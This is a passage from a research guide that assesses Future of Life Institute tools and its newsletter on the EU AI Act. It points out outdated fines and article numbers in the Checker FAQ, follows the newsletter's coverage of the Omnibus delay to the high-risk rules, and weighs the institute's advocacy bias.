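| Prohibited practices | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
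| Data governance and transparency of high-risk systems | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Other duties | €10 million or 2% | €15 million or 3% for most of them |
| Misleading information to authorities | No separate figure | €7.5 million or 1% |

The FAQ therefore overstates some fines and understates others. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this rule to slightly larger companies, except for fines for prohibited practices. If the Canadian company is small and has a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine for breaching Article 16 is €600,000.

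The FAQ's article numbers also come from a draft. It cites Article 55 for help to small businesses and Article 69 for voluntary codes of conduct, but in the law these are Articles 62 and 95. A reader who looks up Article 55 will instead find the duties for models with systemic risk. The FAQ also lists "toys using voice assistance" among prohibited systems, though Article 5 has no general ban on them.

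All of these errors were still on the page on 26 August 2026. To see whether the institute has since updated the Checker, a reader can look for a changelog entry dated after July 2026 and for the two new bans in the list of prohibited practices.

### The Commission's checker

The European Commission's checker also covers providers, deployers and other operators. On 25 August 2026 the Commission still labelled it a beta version and offered it only in English. Its answers are not binding, even though the tool is official. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Calculator*, a page that recommends the checker, warns that the checker gives no legal advice and that its output is not an official position of the Commission.

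ZwillGen found that the Commission's checker worked well for users who already understood their system, giving them a clear outcome with links to the relevant articles. But users had to identify their own role and decide whether they had a general-purpose model or a system, which are the questions the firm's clients most need help with. Software apparently had to meet all five parts of a checklist to count as an AI system, and ticking only three put it outside the Act. The information boxes mostly repeated the law, although some had useful examples, such as which kinds of scraping the Act allows. The firm advises treating the tool as "a starting review, not a decision engine".

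ZwillGen last updated its review in March 2026, so the review can't show how well the Commission has adapted the tool to the Omnibus. Checking whether the tool includes the two new bans is a quick test here too.

The institute's flowchart, which is free to share for non-commercial purposes, helps researchers learn how the Act's questions fit together and compare hypothetical cases. The Commission's checker is better evidence of what the Commission tells businesses, which matters when studying how companies are trying to comply. Neither is evidence that a particular system is high-risk. A researcher who uses either tool should save the answers, the results and the date, so that others can see which legal judgements were the researcher's own. If the case is confidential, it is better to record these by hand when using the institute's web form, because the institute stores the answers of anyone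 who has the results emailed.

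## Following changes, and allowing for the publisher's interests

Starting in November 2025, the Canadian seller of the CV tool could have learned from the Future of Life Institute's newsletter that its deadline was about to move. A flowchart from July 2025 could not have shown this. Of everything the institute publishes about the Act, the newsletter follows changes most closely. It also leaves the most room for the institute's own interests, because someone has to choose what to include.

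### Who writes the newsletter and what is in it

Risto Uuk writes it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) introduced him on 18 October 2026 as head of European policy and research at the institute. According to an undated Tech Policy Press biography, *Risto Uuk*, he also set up the website, is a PhD researcher at KU Leuven working on systemic risks from general-purpose AI, and has done research for the European Commission. He knows the field well and is also a party to some of the debates he summarises.

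In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), dated 24 November, Uuk still described the newsletter as biweekly. This is accurate, since nine issues appeared in the 18 weeks after 1 June 2026. Each issue has two main parts. "Developments", called "Legislative Process" until at least June, covers official steps and political news. "Analyses" summarises articles, reports and open letters, mostly by other people. An item is usually one paragraph with a link to its source.

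The Tech Policy Press biography gives the number of subscribers as more than 45,000, but the figure is undated, so it is only a rough guide. It is easy to confuse with the "60,000+ professionals every week" that the institute mentions at the foot of Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), from 6 October. Those are users of the website's resources, not subscribers.

Uuk and the institute publish a companion podcast, *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, on Apple Podcasts. Each episode is a narrated issue lasting eight to ten minutes. The episode list is a useful index because it shows each issue's date and opening. Listeners need the written version for the links.

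### Following the delay through the issues

The delay of the high-risk rules shows the newsletter's uses and limits. In July 2025 Uuk quoted a Commission spokesperson who had promised "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause". Four months later the Commission was preparing roughly the kind of delay it had ruled out.

| Issue | What Uuk reported | What a reader still had to look up |
|---|---|---|
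| #90, 17 November 2025 | Observers expected the Commission to propose a delay of a year | The proposal itself, which came two days later |
| #91, 1 December 2025 | The Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, until it confirmed that standards and other support were ready | The latest date this allowed |
| #96, 17 February 2026 | Industry groups wanted the changes to go further, while civil society groups warned against weakening rights | The groups' own papers |
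| #98, 24 March 2026 | Parliament's committees backed fixed dates by 101 votes to 9, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position | Where the two positions differed |
| #99, 7 April 2026 | The full Parliament backed the fixed dates by 569 votes to 45 | What the Council would accept |
| #101, 4 May 2026 | Talks between Parliament and Council collapsed over machinery and medical devices | Which date to plan for without a deal (still 2 August 2026) |
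| #102, 20 May 2026 | The two sides agreed on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Formal adoption and publication |

Together, these gave a good account of the politics, but reading only one could be misleading. In #98 and #99, for example, Uuk correctly reported that Parliament wanted to give providers until 2 November 2026 to comply with the watermarking rules, but the final law gives older systems a month longer. The Commission's November 2025 proposal also made the start of the high-risk rules depend on when standards were ready, but the legislators replaced this with fixed dates.

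The gap in the January issue is more serious. In the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #93*, Uuk summarised a law firm's guide for carmakers, which gave August 2026 as the start of the main high-risk rules. That date was still the law, but the Commission had proposed changing it nearly seven weeks before the issue came out, and the issue does not mention the proposal. The closest it comes is a remark in another item that EU officials thought companies and member states needed more time.

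Searching the text of the issues for "omnibus" is a better way to find this material than scanning their titles. Uuk named the issue covering the Commission's proposal after a whistleblower tool, the one covering Parliament's vote "Bridging the Atlantic", and the one covering the final deal after Anthropic's Mythos model. No title from #89 to #103 contains "delay".

The links vary in how close they take a reader to the primary documents. All three items under "Developments" in #115 link to Commission announcements. One is about a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the city council in the earlier example would have to complete. The item correctly gives 2 December 2027 as the date this duty takes effect, but the reader has to go through the announcement to find the template. In #112, both items under "Developments" link to POLITICO's subscription service, which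 many readers can't open. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* relies on reports by POLITICO and Euractiv for the collapse of the talks and does not name the negotiating texts as sources.

In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #102* (2026), Uuk noted that Parliament and the Council still had to adopt the deal formally, and that it would enter into force three days after publication. Both adoptions are easy to confirm elsewhere. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release of 16 June, announces Parliament's approval, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers the Council's approval on 29 June. Until the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, an accurate memo had to give 2 August 2026 as the legal date and December 2027 as the expected one.

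### Using the guides and summaries

The website's guides go out of date faster than the newsletter because readers expect them to be current. The first thing to check on a guide is its date, and any guide from before 27 July 2026 needs to be compared with the amended Act. A notice confirms that a page is outdated, but a page without one may be outdated too, as the institute's page of Act texts was.

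For policy researchers, the most useful guide is probably the one on the enforcement of Chapter V, the chapter on general-purpose models. Eliška Andrš, a policy researcher at the institute, wrote it, and the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* has a summary. The Commission could only start using its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand changes, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. Other parties can set this in motion:

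- National market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems already on the market, can ask the Commission to act.
- Companies that build on a model can complain about its provider.
- The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the AI Office to risks.

The institute's guide dates from 31 March 2026, according to RegImpact's *Enforcement of Chapter V under the EU AI Act* (2026). RegImpact misdescribes the guide, which is a good reason to read the original. RegImpact puts it under the heading "What this rule actually says", although the guide is not a rule. RegImpact also says the guide clarifies liability, but Chapter V sets duties for providers and does not decide who pays for damage.

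Summaries in the newsletter need the same care. In the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, Uuk summarised an article by Joel Christoph on the AI Office's powers. According to the summary, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to comply with requests for information or evaluation. Article 101 also covers breaches of the substantive duties, and the maximum fine is €15 million if that is higher than 3%. A reader who relied on the summary might conclude that a provider could ignore its main duties without risking a fine, as long as it complied with those requests.

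The site's pages on the AI Office and on each member state's plans are most useful together, because enforcement is split between the two levels. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) gives a reliable outline for checking them. National authorities check most AI systems, sometimes with a separate authority for banks or law enforcement, while the AI Office deals with general-purpose models. The outline dates from March 2026, so it doesn't cover the AI Office's new powers under Article 75.

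Readers can easily miss this split in a short news item. In #112, Uuk, summarising a POLITICO report, writes that the AI Office takes charge of "enforcing the Act" in August, but the employer with the CV tool would normally deal with a national authority. An item in #103 is headlined "Poland adopts draft AI regulatory bill", but only a parliamentary committee had adopted it. The relevant parliament or ministry is the place to check the status of a national law.

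The guide to Article 50, on transparency, is a good introduction to who must disclose what. A summary of the guide appeared in #103 on 1 June, so at least the original version predates the Omnibus.

### What the institute wants from the Act

The Future of Life Institute tries to influence the law that it explains. It is on the EU's transparency register, the public list of organisations that lobby EU institutions, and gives its registration number in the podcast's description. It says it built the Compliance Checker because the Act serves its mission. It also comments on detailed rules, as in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Uuk, the newsletter's author, co-wrote an article urging the Commission to resist delay.

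The institute also says, in the podcast's description, that it works closely with leading AI developers when preparing its policy positions, so it is not simply an opponent of industry. Still, readers can reasonably expect its newsletter to favour strict rules and firm enforcement, and its coverage of the delay is a good place to check this.

The reporting of events is largely accurate. Uuk's account of the Commission's proposal in #91 agrees with Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2025), an update from a law firm with business clients. Uuk omits the proposal's date, 19 November, and the new deadline of December 2027, both of which Orrick gives, but includes the Commission's argument that companies needed guidance before enforcement began. The reporting also includes the vote counts, and the dates in #102 are the ones that became law.

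The choice of analyses is less balanced. Issues #93, #99, #101 and #103, from January to June 2026, contain 16. Two are about the institute's own guides and one is by a law firm. None sets out the position of an AI company or a trade association. In #99, which reported Parliament's vote, half a sentence covers the case for delay, which is that it allows time to prepare guidance and standards. A full paragraph covers Amnesty International's view that the Commission's proposals were an unprecedented rollback of digital protections. In another analysis in the same issue, the German Marshall Fund found that the Act itself is unlikely to explain Europe's lag in AI.

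Four issues are a small sample, and the imbalance may have an innocent explanation. Advocacy groups publish their arguments as articles and open letters, which are easy to summarise, while companies often make theirs in meetings. Uuk also covered the other side elsewhere. #89 described the German digital ministry's proposal for one-year extensions and lighter duties, and #96 opened with industry groups that wanted the Omnibus to go further. #101 includes Chancellor Friedrich Merz's complaint that EU rules are a "corset" on industrial AI, although it gives more space to the Social Democrats' objections to his plan.

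The institute is open about its involvement. Uuk identifies Andrš as a colleague and the Article 50 guide as the institute's own, and readers can check the legal text against the Official Journal. But they can't tell from an issue which articles Uuk left out, so the newsletter is a good source for what happened and a weaker one for how opinion was divided. A count of the items supporting the delay, for example, would mostly reflect Uuk's choice of articles.

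### Sources that fill the gaps

Some of the missing arguments are easy to find. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the changes in the Omnibus are "more cosmetic than real" and the EU has only bought itself time. This is almost the reverse of Amnesty's objection, and a paper on the delay should deal with both. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* shows that civil society groups had organised against the proposal before it was made. They argued there was no credible evidence that deregulation was needed.

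For the law-making process, a briefing by Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), explains the legal basis of the Omnibus and its place in a larger package. It also explains the planned "digital fitness check", which Amnesty warned could lead to more deregulation. This is a review of the cumulative impact of the EU's digital laws, on which the Commission consulted until 11 March 2026. For day-to-day negotiations, there is no good official substitute for POLITICO, Euractiv and MLex, where Uuk also gets much of his material.

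The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which links to its news and consultations, is the best source for consultation deadlines. Uuk correctly reported the deadline for the high-risk guidelines consultation in #103, but the Commission later extended it. The deadline for comments on the impact assessment template is 15 January 2027, according to #115. Anyone planning to respond should check that date with the Commission.
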